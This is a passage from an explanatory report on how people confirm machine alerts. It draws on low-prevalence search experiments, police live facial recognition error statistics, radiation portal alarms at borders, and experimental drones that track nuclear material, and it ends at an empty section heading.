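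*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the reviewer's task. Taylor and colleagues had found that rarity no longer caused misses when people simply had to choose the item in each picture that most resembled the target. Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had chosen really was a target, and the rare-target effect returned at that step.

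In an alert system, the machine does the first step and the reviewer does the second, so the result suggests that the machine's selection won't protect the reviewer from the effect unless it also makes true alerts reasonably common. The skin-image experiment supports this, because people judged one picture at a time and still missed more cancers when cancers were rarer. Dewis and colleagues also cite eye-tracking studies in which people were more likely to reject a rare target even when they looked directly at it.

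A reviewer who trusted the machine might behave differently from someone checking their own choice. The face-matching experiments found that people lean towards a machine's answer of "same", which would reduce wrong dismissals. Long experience of false alerts has the opposite effect. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger after a year in which every alert had been false.

When people compare faces, the error they are likely to make depends on the type of check. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, found that when photographs nearly always matched, people often failed to notice the few that didn't. A rare impostor can easily pass a guard at a badge gate for this reason, because nearly everyone the guard sees is the person on the badge. A watchlist reviewer sees mostly strangers and is likely to make the opposite error,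 dismissing a true match. A guard who moves from the gate to watchlist review may therefore need to correct for the opposite habit.

### Putting test threats into the work

During ordinary screening, airport X-ray machines in many countries add a stored image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. If the screener reports it, the machine immediately displays a message that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and to send those who do badly for more training. The tests might also improve detection directly by making threats seem less rare.

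Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 test displays among the ordinary ones. Every test display contained a T, and students got feedback after answering it. In another version, the researchers put 50 tests with feedback in a single group halfway through, and half of those contained a T. In both versions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without tests, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

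The benefit depended on what the tests contained. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every test contained the same letter, students became better at finding only that letter. Testing guards only with clear, front-facing photographs might therefore not help them detect an intruder in a cap and mask.

A third experiment tracked students' eyes and helps to show whether the method would work for alerts. Detection rose from 68.0% without tests to 75.6% with them, mainly because students looked at more of the targets. The share they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They didn't become significantly better at recognising a target once they were looking at it.

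This is good news for airport screeners, who have to search a whole bag. It is less encouraging for alert reviewers, whose only task is to recognise the threat in the image the machine has selected. Test alerts may still make them less strict, but these results don't show this effect.

Tests also take up time. In the first experiment, 50 extra displays added a fifth to the work and raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. At the site with ten false alerts a day, three test alerts a day would bring the share of matches to about 23%. Three more reviews a day would add little work, but test matches would then outnumber real intruders by more than 1,000 to one.

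A reviewer might learn from this that a convincing match is almost certainly a test. The system should therefore reveal a test as soon as the reviewer answers, before anyone sends guards, and the site should treat a slow answer as a failure. Reviewers could also learn to recognise tests by details such as the unnatural edges of a projected image or the face of a colleague who often plays the intruder. Their test scores would then be better than their performance with real threats.

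The letter experiments can't show how likely reviewers are to recognise test items, because a test display looked just like an ordinary one until the student answered. A site could check by comparing reviewers' results on old and new test items. If reviewers do much better on the old ones, they have probably learned to recognise them. Regularly replacing the items would help, but someone has to produce realistic new ones.

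More frequent targets can also make people accept more false alerts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe's group had tried. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. In the camera example, a strict reviewer who relaxed from accepting 55% of true alerts to accepting 90% would confirm about 182 false alerts a year instead of nine.

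### Other remedies and their costs

Feedback by itself seems to matter less than how common reviewers think threats are. In a fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether feedback was necessary and concluded that the tests worked by changing that belief. Feedback is still useful for training reviewers and detecting when one has become careless, so a site that already runs tests has good reason to provide it.

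Shorter watches are a natural response to fading attention, especially if mind wandering causes as many misses as Dewis and colleagues think. But their experiment didn't include breaks, so it doesn't show how long a watch should be. Becker and colleagues suggest using test items to track each person's performance and identify when they need a break. Shorter watches require more staff, or more handovers if guards rotate between the screen and other duties, and an alert can go unanswered during a handover.

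Giving reviewers an unrelated task to keep them alert may not help. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* describes an experiment in which people watched moving displays for a rare or a frequent event, and some also responded to occasional red flashes. The extra task narrowed the difference in miss rates between rare and frequent events only because people missed more of the frequent ones.

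Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have also had little success. Becker and colleagues list experiments that made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, or split each picture in two. None removed the rare-target effect. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more rare targets than common ones.

Rewards have shown more promise. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards than when all rewards were equal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. Paying guards for every threat they reported would encourage them to confirm false alerts. A site could avoid this by rewarding correct answers on both true and false test alerts.

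Adding a second reviewer costs more, and experiments have had mixed results on whether two people miss fewer rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images worked no better than double screening. A second reviewer can prevent wrong dismissals only if either reviewer may escalate an alert alone.

Reducing nuisance alarms addresses the cause of the loss of trust. Frequent nuisance alarms helped hide a real intrusion at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, in 2012. Removing the causes of these alarms costs money, but unlike raising the alert threshold, it doesn't make the site miss more intruders.

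Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms did more damage than missed failures, but their students could see the gauge for themselves and caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed. A guard can't compare 10,000 faces a day with a watchlist to catch what the camera has missed. Raising the alert threshold on such a system would preserve the guard's trust but let more intruders through unseen.

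## Records and tests of systems in use

Police forces that use live face recognition publish counts of the alerts it raises in real use, mostly in busy streets. The state police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial on 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near a marked van compared passers-by with a list of people who were wanted, missing or under legal restrictions, and officers checked every alert before acting. According to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong.

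The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, the share of all faces that set off a wrong alert. The nine errors were 3.1% of the alerts. The first figure matters to a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the second. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review on the trial's interim results, urges police to publish both figures, along with the interventions that followed. The interim count was eight wrong alerts out of 209, or 0.0009% of about 905,000 faces and 3.8% of alerts.

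Nine errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the trial ran much longer under the same conditions, the share of wrong alerts could plausibly settle anywhere between 1.4% and 5.8%.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system raised one alert, which was false. It therefore had a lower rate of false alerts per face than the system in Western Australia, but a higher share of its alerts were false.

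| Place and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, London, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| London streets, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| London streets, January to October 2026 | About 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
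| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The Oxford Circus figures come from Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance. In a trial at the port of Holyhead, the Home Office set the same 0.1% target for false alerts as the railway police, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The Oxford Circus deployment would have met that target even though seven of its eight alerts were wrong.

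The share of alerts that are false depends partly on how many wanted people are in the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the Western Australian cameras raised about one alert for every 14,900 faces, and one for every 4,200 elsewhere. If strangers set off false alerts at the same rate everywhere, about one in ten alerts at the show would have been false, even with the same camera and threshold.

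A longer watchlist makes it more likely that a passer-by resembles someone on it by chance, but also that the passer-by really is on it. London's street cameras use a list of about 17,000 to 19,000 people, whereas the railway police usually list several hundred to a few thousand.

A record with no errors can overstate a system's accuracy. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, none of them false. A system whose alerts were wrong 3% of the time would have about a 16% chance of producing 61 correct alerts in a row, so Sussex's system may be no more accurate than Western Australia's.

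Police can count alerts exactly, but they often have to estimate the number of faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, put the 2025 total at more than three million in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts it at more than 3.5 million, and Biometric Update reports a police figure of 4.2 million. Depending on which total is used, the error rate per face varies by up to 40%, but the error rate per alert stays the same.

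### What officers did with the alerts

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments of live facial recognition between 6 January and 16 October. Its entries add up to 2,878 alerts. Officers made 1,496 arrests, recorded another outcome for 312 alerts and took "no action" on 1,051, or 37%. The totals are approximate because a few entries are inconsistent. The entry for a deployment in Bromley on 29 September, for example, shows seven alerts and four arrests, but none of the alerts is classed as true or false.

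The 37% is probably not the share of alerts on which people overruled the machine. The log classes all but about 80 of the 2,878 alerts as "true alerts confirmed". The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for police in England and Wales, defines a confirmed true alert as one where someone has engaged with the person and established that they are the one on the watchlist. If the log follows this definition, officers had confirmed the identity of more than 900 of the people on whom they took no action.

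One likely reason is that some people are on the watchlist because of court orders, not because they are wanted. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) describes a convicted stalker whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet history. After a camera flagged him in Lewisham, officers found that he was using a private browsing app, and he went to prison. If he had been obeying the order, the alert would have been just as correct but would not have led to an arrest. In Western Australia, police identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, more people than they arrested.

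The log has separate columns for "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" false alerts. Under the College of Policing's definitions, the unconfirmed ones would be those that an operator rejects by looking at the images, before anyone approaches the person. All 17 false alerts are in the "confirmed" column. Read literally, this means that image review caught none of the false alerts in 2026, and officers discovered them all only after approaching the person. But the log doesn't define its columns, and staff may use "confirmed" more loosely than the College does.

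Metropolitan Police figures suggest that officers' review caught some false alerts. The force's live facial recognition system wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, according to *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. No false alert led to an arrest.

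If reviewers rejected all four of those alerts, they caught 40% of the false alerts and accepted 60%, compared with the 5% accepted by the reviewer in the camera example. The London result is closer to the passport experiment, in which staff chose a stranger on about half of the lists that contained no match. With only ten cases, the share that reviewers catch could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The 40% may also be too high, because some of the four people may have walked away before an officer reached them.

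The officers' conversations with people in the street seem to have corrected the remaining errors. An officer can gather new evidence by asking for a name and a document, while the operator has only the two photographs that the software has already compared. A site can copy this arrangement at a staffed entrance, but not when the suspected intruder may be armed.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. To settle whether chance can explain the figure, the force would need to estimate the ethnic make-up of the crowds it scanned. Eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about one time in 18 if half the people scanned were black, and about one time in 630 if 30% were.

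London's reviewers have a very different job from a guard who sees one real intruder a year. More than 99% of their alerts are true, so a reviewer who accepted every alert without looking would hardly ever be wrong. The main risk is that reviewers will stop checking, as people tend to do with a machine that is nearly always right, whereas the guard is more likely to stop believing the alerts. They do have time to check, since a typical deployment produces about ten alerts in about five hours, or one every half hour. One of the busiest, in Croydon on 16 April, produced 18 alerts in 147 minutes.

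Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found in an audit that the Metropolitan Police didn't refresh its training in live face recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the force's overall data protection arrangements for the technology as "reasonable".

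### The same performance at a guarded site

In 2026, the false alert rate of London's cameras was about 270 times lower than the 0.1% limit, which the camera example used as the actual rate. At London's rate, a site that scans 10,000 faces a day would get about 13 false alerts a year instead of the example's 3,650. If the camera still detected 90% of intruders and one came each year, about one alert in 16 would be real, instead of one in 4,000.

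The reviewer's skill then makes a much greater difference. If a reviewer accepted 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, about 55% of confirmed alerts would be real. If the reviewer instead accepted 60% of false alerts, as London's reviewers may have done in 2024 and 2025, only about 9% would be real.

Under the illustrative costs used earlier, sending guards is worthwhile once the chance of a real intruder exceeds about 6%. The skilled reviewer's confirmation is more than enough to justify sending them. The less skilled reviewer's is barely enough, and a small change in the costs or the base rate could reverse the decision. With the original camera, a call-out was worthwhile only if two independent reviewers agreed, so a more selective camera can replace the second reviewer.

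The number of faces scanned may be a poor guide to the number of false alerts at a workplace such as a nuclear plant, because the cameras there scan the same employees every day, while a street camera scans mostly different people. An employee who closely resembles someone on the watchlist could set off an alert on every shift. Guards would soon recognise that employee, and the site could prevent the repeated alerts by having the software also compare flagged faces with staff photographs. But a guard who had dismissed alerts for the same employee 50 times might also dismiss an alert for the person on the watchlist.

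The calculation also assumes that the stricter camera still detects 90% of intruders. The London log does not support that assumption, because the force kept the threshold at 0.64 throughout. A system with a higher threshold raises fewer false alerts but also misses more of the people on the list.

### Threats that leave no record

The railway trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time without producing a true alert. This could mean that nobody on the watchlist walked past the cameras in six months, or that several people did and the cameras missed them.

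Investigators usually can't check afterwards whether a system missed someone. When a face doesn't set off an alert, police in Western Australia delete its data immediately and blur it on the operator's screen. This protects people who have done nothing wrong, but it also destroys the evidence of any miss. A force would discover a miss only if it later learned by other means that a wanted person had passed the camera at a particular time.

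Wrong dismissals leave slightly more evidence, because the system did raise an alert. But police record a wrongly dismissed alert as the system's error, so nobody has a reason to review it. At the railway stations, the police delete alert images within 24 hours, so a supervisor would have to get a second opinion before then.

The opposite error, accepting a false alert, can also go unrecorded. If an operator accepts an alert for the wrong person, and that person leaves the station before an officer can speak to them, the alert can be recorded as true but unconfirmed. About 50 of the London alerts in 2026 are in this category, less than 2% of the total. If only a third of them were wrong, the number of false alerts would double.

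### Sending known people past the camera

A test avoids these problems because the organisers know the right answer beforehand. Police already measure the true recognition rate this way, using a test list of colleagues that the College of Policing calls a Blue Watchlist.

Ten walks can reveal a serious fault, but they are too few to establish a recognition rate. A system that flags the person on nine of ten walks could have a long-run rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 out of 100, the plausible range is 82% to 95%. The walks should also vary in light, crowding and clothing, because a hundred passes by one bareheaded officer at noon would be a poor guide to how well the system recognizes a person in a cap at dusk.

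The standard calculation measures only whether the machine raises an alert. To find wrong dismissals, the organisers would also have to send the test alerts to the reviewer without marking them as tests, and count how many the reviewer accepts. Suppose 200 people on the test list walk past, the camera flags 180, and the reviewer accepts 162. The camera missed 10% and the reviewer dismissed 10% of the rest, so the site detected 81%. If the organisers recorded only the final result, they wouldn't know whether to change the threshold or retrain the reviewer.

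In a covert test at an airport checkpoint, a tester carries a hidden weapon or dummy explosive, so the organisers know that any passenger lane that lets the tester through has failed. Threat image projection tests only whether the screener recognises a stored image, but a covert test also shows whether the machine displays the threat clearly and whether staff search the right bag. Unless the organisers record which step failed, however, the result doesn't show whether the screener missed the threat.

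The equivalent for a fence is a staged intrusion in which an alarm-station operator has to assess the alarm. Sandia's tests of combined sensors involved no reviewers, so a site that installed a combined-sensor system would still have to measure its probability of assessment.

Test results probably overstate how well the system works. Colleagues who volunteer for a watchlist test can supply recent, well-lit photographs, whereas a wanted person's picture may be years old. The volunteers also have no reason to hide their faces, and the reviewer may know them. Borrowing staff from another site and using their old identity photographs would make the test harder.

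### What a laboratory ranking adds

The Western Australian force points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and Britain's National Physical Laboratory have tested its face-recognition algorithm. NIST runs a continuing evaluation of one-to-many search. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of biometric systems, announced that its algorithm ranked first in most of the evaluation's scenarios, including searches of police photographs of 12 million people.

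A supplier that ranks first has an obvious interest in publicising the result, and a ranking doesn't tell an operator how many errors to expect. NIST measures two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone who isn't enrolled that return a match. Both depend on the number of people enrolled and the threshold, and the first also depends on how many candidates from the list someone examines (NIST, 2021). An operator would need both rates at its own threshold and with a watchlist of similar length.

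An algorithm's measured error rate also depends on the pictures used to test it. In the 2021 edition, NIST removed images that didn't belong in its sets of frontal police photographs, including profile views, tattoos of faces, and faces on T-shirts. The false negative rates of all the algorithms fell, although the algorithms themselves hadn't changed. A camera above a station concourse will capture many profiles and half-hidden faces, and its operator can't exclude them.

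A good result also applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that algorithms NEC and Idemia supply to police performed well in British tests, but that the tests also showed that relying on another company's years-old algorithm could produce disproportionate differences between demographic groups. Operators should therefore publish the version they use and repeat their own tests whenever they change it.

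Even a perfect laboratory test of the software would leave out the person who confirms the alert. NIST's figures can help an operator estimate how many alerts a reviewer will face, but the operator has to measure separately how the reviewer handles them.

### Figures that an operator should publish

Britain's police inspectorate has suggested that forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well face recognition works in investigations, according to Biometric Update. The British government keeps no central record of arrests resulting from live face recognition, but it plans to create an independent body with the power to pause the technology's use. Such a body, or the regulator of a nuclear site, would need at least the following figures to judge a confirmation step.

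| Figure | What it makes it possible to calculate |
|---|---|
| Faces or events examined, threshold, and length of any watchlist | How often the machine raises false alerts under known conditions |
| All alerts, including any that software discards before a person sees them | The reviewers' workload and the share of alerts that are true |
| Alerts that reviewers accept and dismiss before anyone responds | How often people overrule the machine |
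| What responders found after each accepted alert, with unresolved cases listed separately | How many wrong confirmations reviewers make |
| Planted threats: how many the organisers sent, the machine flagged and the reviewers accepted | Missed threats and wrong dismissals, as separate rates |
| Planted false alerts: how many reviewers saw and how many they accepted | How well reviewers reject lookalikes |
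| Time from each alert to the reviewer's decision | Whether responders could still have arrived in time |

The second row matters more as operators add software that sorts alerts before a person sees them. If a model discards 95% of alerts as harmless, reviewers will have less work, and more of the alerts they see will be true. But a true alert that the model discards is a missed threat, and a count of only the alerts that reach a person would leave it out. Someone should check a random sample of the discarded alerts, as with airport bags that software clears automatically.

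Planted false alerts are necessary because good systems produce too few false alerts in normal use to test reviewers. At London's rate of 17 false alerts in more than nine months, spread over many reviewers, a supervisor would wait years to learn whether a given reviewer can reject a lookalike. Showing each reviewer 100 planted lookalikes would give a usable estimate in an afternoon, although people who know they are being tested may look more carefully than they do at work. Mixing a few planted lookalikes into each shift would take longer but give a more realistic result.

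A nuclear site has good reason not to publish its detection rates, because an intruder could use them to choose when or where to break in. It can instead share them confidentially with its regulator. The public could still learn how many tests the site ran and whether the regulator accepted the results.

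## Radiation alarms and drones that track nuclear material

Customs officers have checked radiation alarms at borders since the early 2000s, and their work provides the best operational record of people confirming a machine's alerts about nuclear material. Drones that find and follow such material are still experimental. Border checks and drone tracking both depend on distinguishing a real source from natural radiation.

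### How a count becomes an alert

A gamma-ray detector counts the rays that interact with it. Rocks, building materials and cosmic rays produce some background counts everywhere, and the number varies randomly from second to second. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their standard deviation is the square root of their average. If the background averages 100 counts a second, the standard deviation is 10 and most readings fall between 80 and 120.

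Suppose the software raises an alert at 130 or more counts in a second. With no source nearby, chance alone produces such a reading in about 0.23% of seconds, or about 200 false alerts a day. Raising the threshold to 150 reduces this to about one false alert every six days. But a source that adds 30 counts a second would reach the lower threshold in about half of all seconds, and the higher one in only 5%.

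Counting for longer helps more than moving the threshold, although a detector that passes the source quickly doesn't have time to do it. Over four seconds, the background averages 400 counts with a standard deviation of 20, and the source adds 120. A threshold of 490 still produces only about one false alert every six days, but the detector now catches the source in 91% of four-second periods.

The background also changes from place to place. The US Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2018 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2019) found a ninefold difference between the border sites with the highest and lowest backgrounds. Vehicles also lower the count whenever they enter a monitor, according to *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* (2003). They block some of the natural radiation, so a weak source inside a vehicle may only bring the count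 back to normal. Alarm software has to allow for this drop.

The energies of the gamma rays are more informative than their number, because each isotope emits rays at its own energies. Caesium-137, which many of these trials use, has its main line at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). In *Mobile Object Tracking in Panoramic Video and LiDAR for Radiological Source-Object Attribution*, Marshall, Cooper and colleagues (2023) looked for this line by counting only the rays between 600 and 725 keV. If 10 of the 100 background counts and 15 of the source's 30 fall in such a range, the source raises the count 4.7 standard deviations above the background instead of three. Their software also identifies the isotope, which gives a reviewer much more information than a high count does.

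### Distance, shielding and speed

*Demonstration of a new CLLBC-based gamma- and neutron-sensitive free-moving omnidirectional imaging detector*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the basic relation, which ignores absorption by the air:

expected counts from the source = (source strength × detector's effective area × counting time) ÷ (4π × distance²)

Doubling the distance therefore cuts the signal to a quarter. A source that adds 120 counts a second at 10 metres adds 30 at 20 metres and about 13 at 30 metres. Shielding weakens the signal further, and each extra centimetre removes the same fraction of what is left. Only about one in twelve of caesium's main gamma rays passes through two centimetres of lead unscattered. Behind that much lead, the same source would add about 10 counts a second at 10 metres, no more than the normal variation in the background.

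Plutonium also emits neutrons, however, and lead stops few of them. The Berkeley detector counts both neutrons and gamma rays, so it can also detect plutonium behind lead by its neutrons.

A faster drone spends less time near a radiation source. The signal it detects grows in proportion to that time, but the random variation in the background grows only with the square root of the time, so flying twice as fast makes the source stand out about 30% less. A drone finds weak sources best when it flies low and slowly, but it then covers less ground.

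Height also blurs the measurements. Sinclair and McCormack describe a 2012 Canadian trial in which a helicopter surveyed radioactive material that an explosion had scattered. From 15 metres up, the contaminated patch seemed to be more than 100 metres across. When the researchers corrected for the blurring, the estimated width fell to 30 to 40 metres and the estimated peak concentration more than doubled.

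### Estimating where the source is

Two readings taken in different places narrow down where a source could be. Suppose a source adds 100 counts a second at point A and 25 at point B, 30 metres away. The source must be twice as far from B as from A. On flat ground, it could be anywhere on a circle whose diameter runs from a point 10 metres from A towards B to a point 30 metres from A in the opposite direction. A third reading taken off the line through A and B rules out most of the circle.

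An algorithm does the same with hundreds of readings. It tries many combinations of source position and strength, calculates the counts each would have produced along the route, and chooses the one that best matches the measurements. A directional detector such as ARDUO makes this easier.

The route still matters. The Berkeley team drove their detector along a straight road past parked vehicles with hidden sources. At about 15 km/h, the software correctly located a neutron source in the boot of a car. At about 30 km/h, it couldn't determine which side of the road the source was on.

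The team had also hidden two barium sources on opposite sides of the road. The algorithm assumed there was only one and placed it in the middle of the road, where there was no source. The predicted counts fitted the measured ones badly, which could have alerted a reviewer to the error, but a reviewer who saw only the marker on the map would have had no reason to suspect it.

Sinclair and McCormack allow for more than one source by dividing the ground into 300 squares and using software to estimate how much radiation comes from each. On the there-and-back flight described earlier, this method located both caesium sources, including the one off the flight path that individual direction readings couldn't pinpoint. It also mapped the uncertainty, which showed that radioactive material could be present in an area some distance from the flight path. A search team therefore needs to know whether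 a blank area on the map means that the detector found nothing or that it couldn't have found anything.

### What drones have done in trials

Natural Resources Canada uses crewed aircraft and trucks for radiation surveys, but its drone detector is part of the agency's research programme. Eggers and Sample listed drones that track stolen material among applications, some of which were not yet in use in 2020.

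In *RADRON*, Stibinger, Baca and colleagues (2025) report the closest thing to real tracking. They put a 40-gram gamma-ray camera on each of three small drones. Each usable gamma ray places the source somewhere on the surface of a cone, and the drones share these cones by radio. After a first search, the drones circle the estimated position and keep correcting it. In seven trials, a remotely controlled walking robot carried a caesium source around a 40-by-50-metre open field.

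The table gives source strengths in megabecquerels (MBq), or millions of radioactive decays per second.

| Trial | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sinclair and McCormack, one drone at 10 m | Two fixed caesium sources, about 160 MBq each | Found both from one there-and-back flight |
| Berkeley detector, one drone at 4–5 m | Shielded caesium in a parked car, plutonium substitute in a parked van | Identified both vehicles |
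| Stibinger and colleagues, three drones | Fixed caesium source, 179 MBq | First estimate after 105 seconds, median error 2.7 m |
| Stibinger and colleagues, three drones | Fixed caesium source, 2,000 MBq | First estimate after 30 seconds, median error 3.5 m |
| Stibinger and colleagues, three drones | Moving caesium source, 2,000 MBq | First estimate after 46 seconds, median error 3.5 m |

The three drones could follow the source at up to 3 metres a second (about 11 km/h). One or two drones failed at that speed in every attempt. A van in city traffic often moves four times as fast, among other vehicles and between buildings that block both the radiation and the drones' path.

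All of these flights had a real source to find, so they can't show how often the systems would raise a false alert. There were also too few flights to establish a detection rate. An agency that wanted to use such a drone would need many more flights, including some with no source and some with harmless sources such as medical isotopes.

### How officers resolve alarms at the border

At American ports of entry, vehicles and containers pass between panels of detectors called radiation portal monitors. US Customs and Border Protection had 1,250 of them in October 2020, according to *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. When a monitor alarms, an officer sends the vehicle to secondary inspection. If the port has a secondary inspection area, the agency's rules require officers to resolve every confirmed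 alarm there by identifying the material and assessing the threat it might pose.

The United States has also helped install more than 3,700 monitors in 63 other countries. ORNL analysed about 70 million passages through them in the year to September 2018, using data that some of those countries chose to share. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Type of site | Average passages per lane each day | Share that set off an alarm | Alarms per lane each day |
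|---|---|---|---|
| Seaport | 378 | 1.66% | 6.3 |
| Vehicle crossing | 491 | 0.33% | 1.6 |
| Airport | 638 | 0.04% | 0.3 |

Naturally radioactive cargo is the most common cause of gamma alarms. Ceramic tiles, some fertilisers and many abrasives contain enough uranium, thorium or potassium to set off a monitor, and seaports handle them in bulk. Airports handle little of this cargo, but one patient who has recently had a radioactive treatment or scan can set off several alarms. Nearby X-ray machines and faulty detectors also cause some alarms.

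ORNL's rates imply about 2,300 alarms a year in an average seaport lane. Even if a smuggler set off one of them each year, more than 99.9% would have harmless causes. Officers there face nearly the same problem as the guard in the camera example.

Unlike that guard, they can get new evidence. HSToday, an American security news site, describes how an officer in secondary inspection uses a hand-held detector to find the source of the radiation. Operators in the alarm station also have camera images, X-ray scans and the cargo declaration, according to *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal*. A load of tiles should raise the radiation count along the whole container, so a sharp peak at one end needs another explanation. An officer who reads "tiles" on the declaration and looks no further could let through a radioactive source hidden among the tiles.

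Some readings go straight to specialists. Undated slides published by the American Association of Port Authorities tell officers to back away from a shipment until their pocket detector's reading falls from 9 to 8. If that takes more than 10 feet (3 metres), or if they detect any neutrons, they must isolate the shipment and call in experts. These rules bring in experts even when the case doesn't seem difficult to the officer, which is useful when nearly every previous alarm was harmless.

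Like the police records, these can't show how often reviewers wrongly dismiss a true alarm, because an officer who mistakes a smuggled source for a medical one will record the alarm as harmless.

### What better software has changed

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed an algorithm that makes American radiation monitors ignore more low-level radiation. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings, a total reduction of more than 230,000, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). PNNL (2016) announced that 70% of the sites that adopted the new settings reported safety improvements because of less congestion.

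If none of the alarms that disappeared at seaports was a real threat, each remaining alarm is about 4.5 times as likely to be real as an alarm was before. The drop in alarms doesn't prove that none was real, because a threshold high enough to prevent alarms from tiles might also prevent them from a well-shielded source. Only tests with real sources in realistic cargo can show whether it does.

Researchers have tried to reduce nuisance alarms with machine learning since at least 2008, when *The use of artificial neural networks in PVT-based radiation portal monitors* (Kangas, Keller and colleagues) reported that neural networks could do so. Replacing the equipment has been harder. HSToday reports that new monitors for busy American ports produced more nuisance alarms in tests than planned. Sandia National Laboratories' *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports* describes another prototype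 in testing, meant to send fewer vehicles to secondary inspection.

A monitor may also be quiet because it is broken. The inspector general found that American monitors couldn't alert officers immediately to a malfunction, and that some ports' written procedures left out the required checks that a monitor still responded to radiation. In January 2021, the agency ordered its ports to add these checks to their procedures. Without them, a fault can go unnoticed for longer on a monitor that rarely raises alarms.

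### What a reviewer of a drone track must establish

A person reviewing a drone's track has to answer more questions than a border officer does, from further away and while the vehicle is moving. The officer can stop the vehicle, open it and hold a detector against the cargo.

| Question | Useful evidence | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source real? | A second pass and a clear peak in the energy spectrum | Accepting a random rise or a change in the background |
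| Is it the missing material? | The isotope, the estimated strength, and the time and place of the theft | Following a hospital patient or a legal industrial source |
| Which vehicle is carrying it? | Counts that rise and fall with one vehicle's movements | Following the car behind |
| Can police stop the vehicle safely? | A current view of the driver, passengers and bystanders | Treating a confirmed source as permission to use force |

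Doubts about the first three questions compound. A reviewer might be 95% sure that the source is real, 80% sure that a real source is the missing material, and 90% sure that the vehicle is the right one. The chance that all three are true is only about 68%.

The isotope is usually the strongest evidence about the second question. If a site has lost plutonium and the drone finds only iodine-131, the driver is much more likely to be a medical patient than someone who stole the plutonium. The estimate of the source's strength is less reliable. Even in a laboratory, with the detector within a metre or so of the sources, the Berkeley software's final estimates were 27% too low for one source and 37% too high for another. Unknown shielding in a van could cause much larger errors.

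Marshall and colleagues investigated the third question with a detector vehicle instead of a drone. They hid a caesium source of about 69 MBq, shielded by two centimetres of lead, in the boot of a car. The car and the detector vehicle drove past each other through a mock intersection with pedestrians, parked cars and another car following. Software tracked every vehicle and pedestrian, calculated the counts that each would have produced if it carried the source, and ruled out those whose calculated counts didn't match the measured ones.

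At 10 mph (16 km/h), the software identified the right car in 18 of 19 trials using video, and in all 19 using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. At 20 mph, it identified the right car in 20 of 23 trials using video and in all 23 using lidar. For these results, the researchers also used lidar to work out the detector vehicle's own position. When they used satellite and motion sensors for that instead, the software identified the right car from video in only 10 of the 23 faster trials, mostly because it could not track vehicles consistently. With lidar, it still identified the right car in 22.

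The researchers thought that an operator watching the data would have recognised the right car in some of the trials where the software did not, but they didn't test this with operators. The idea is plausible because a person can see that the counts peaked as a particular car went by. But the reviewer would need to see the counts alongside the video, not just a box that the software has drawn around one car.

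### When the track is lost

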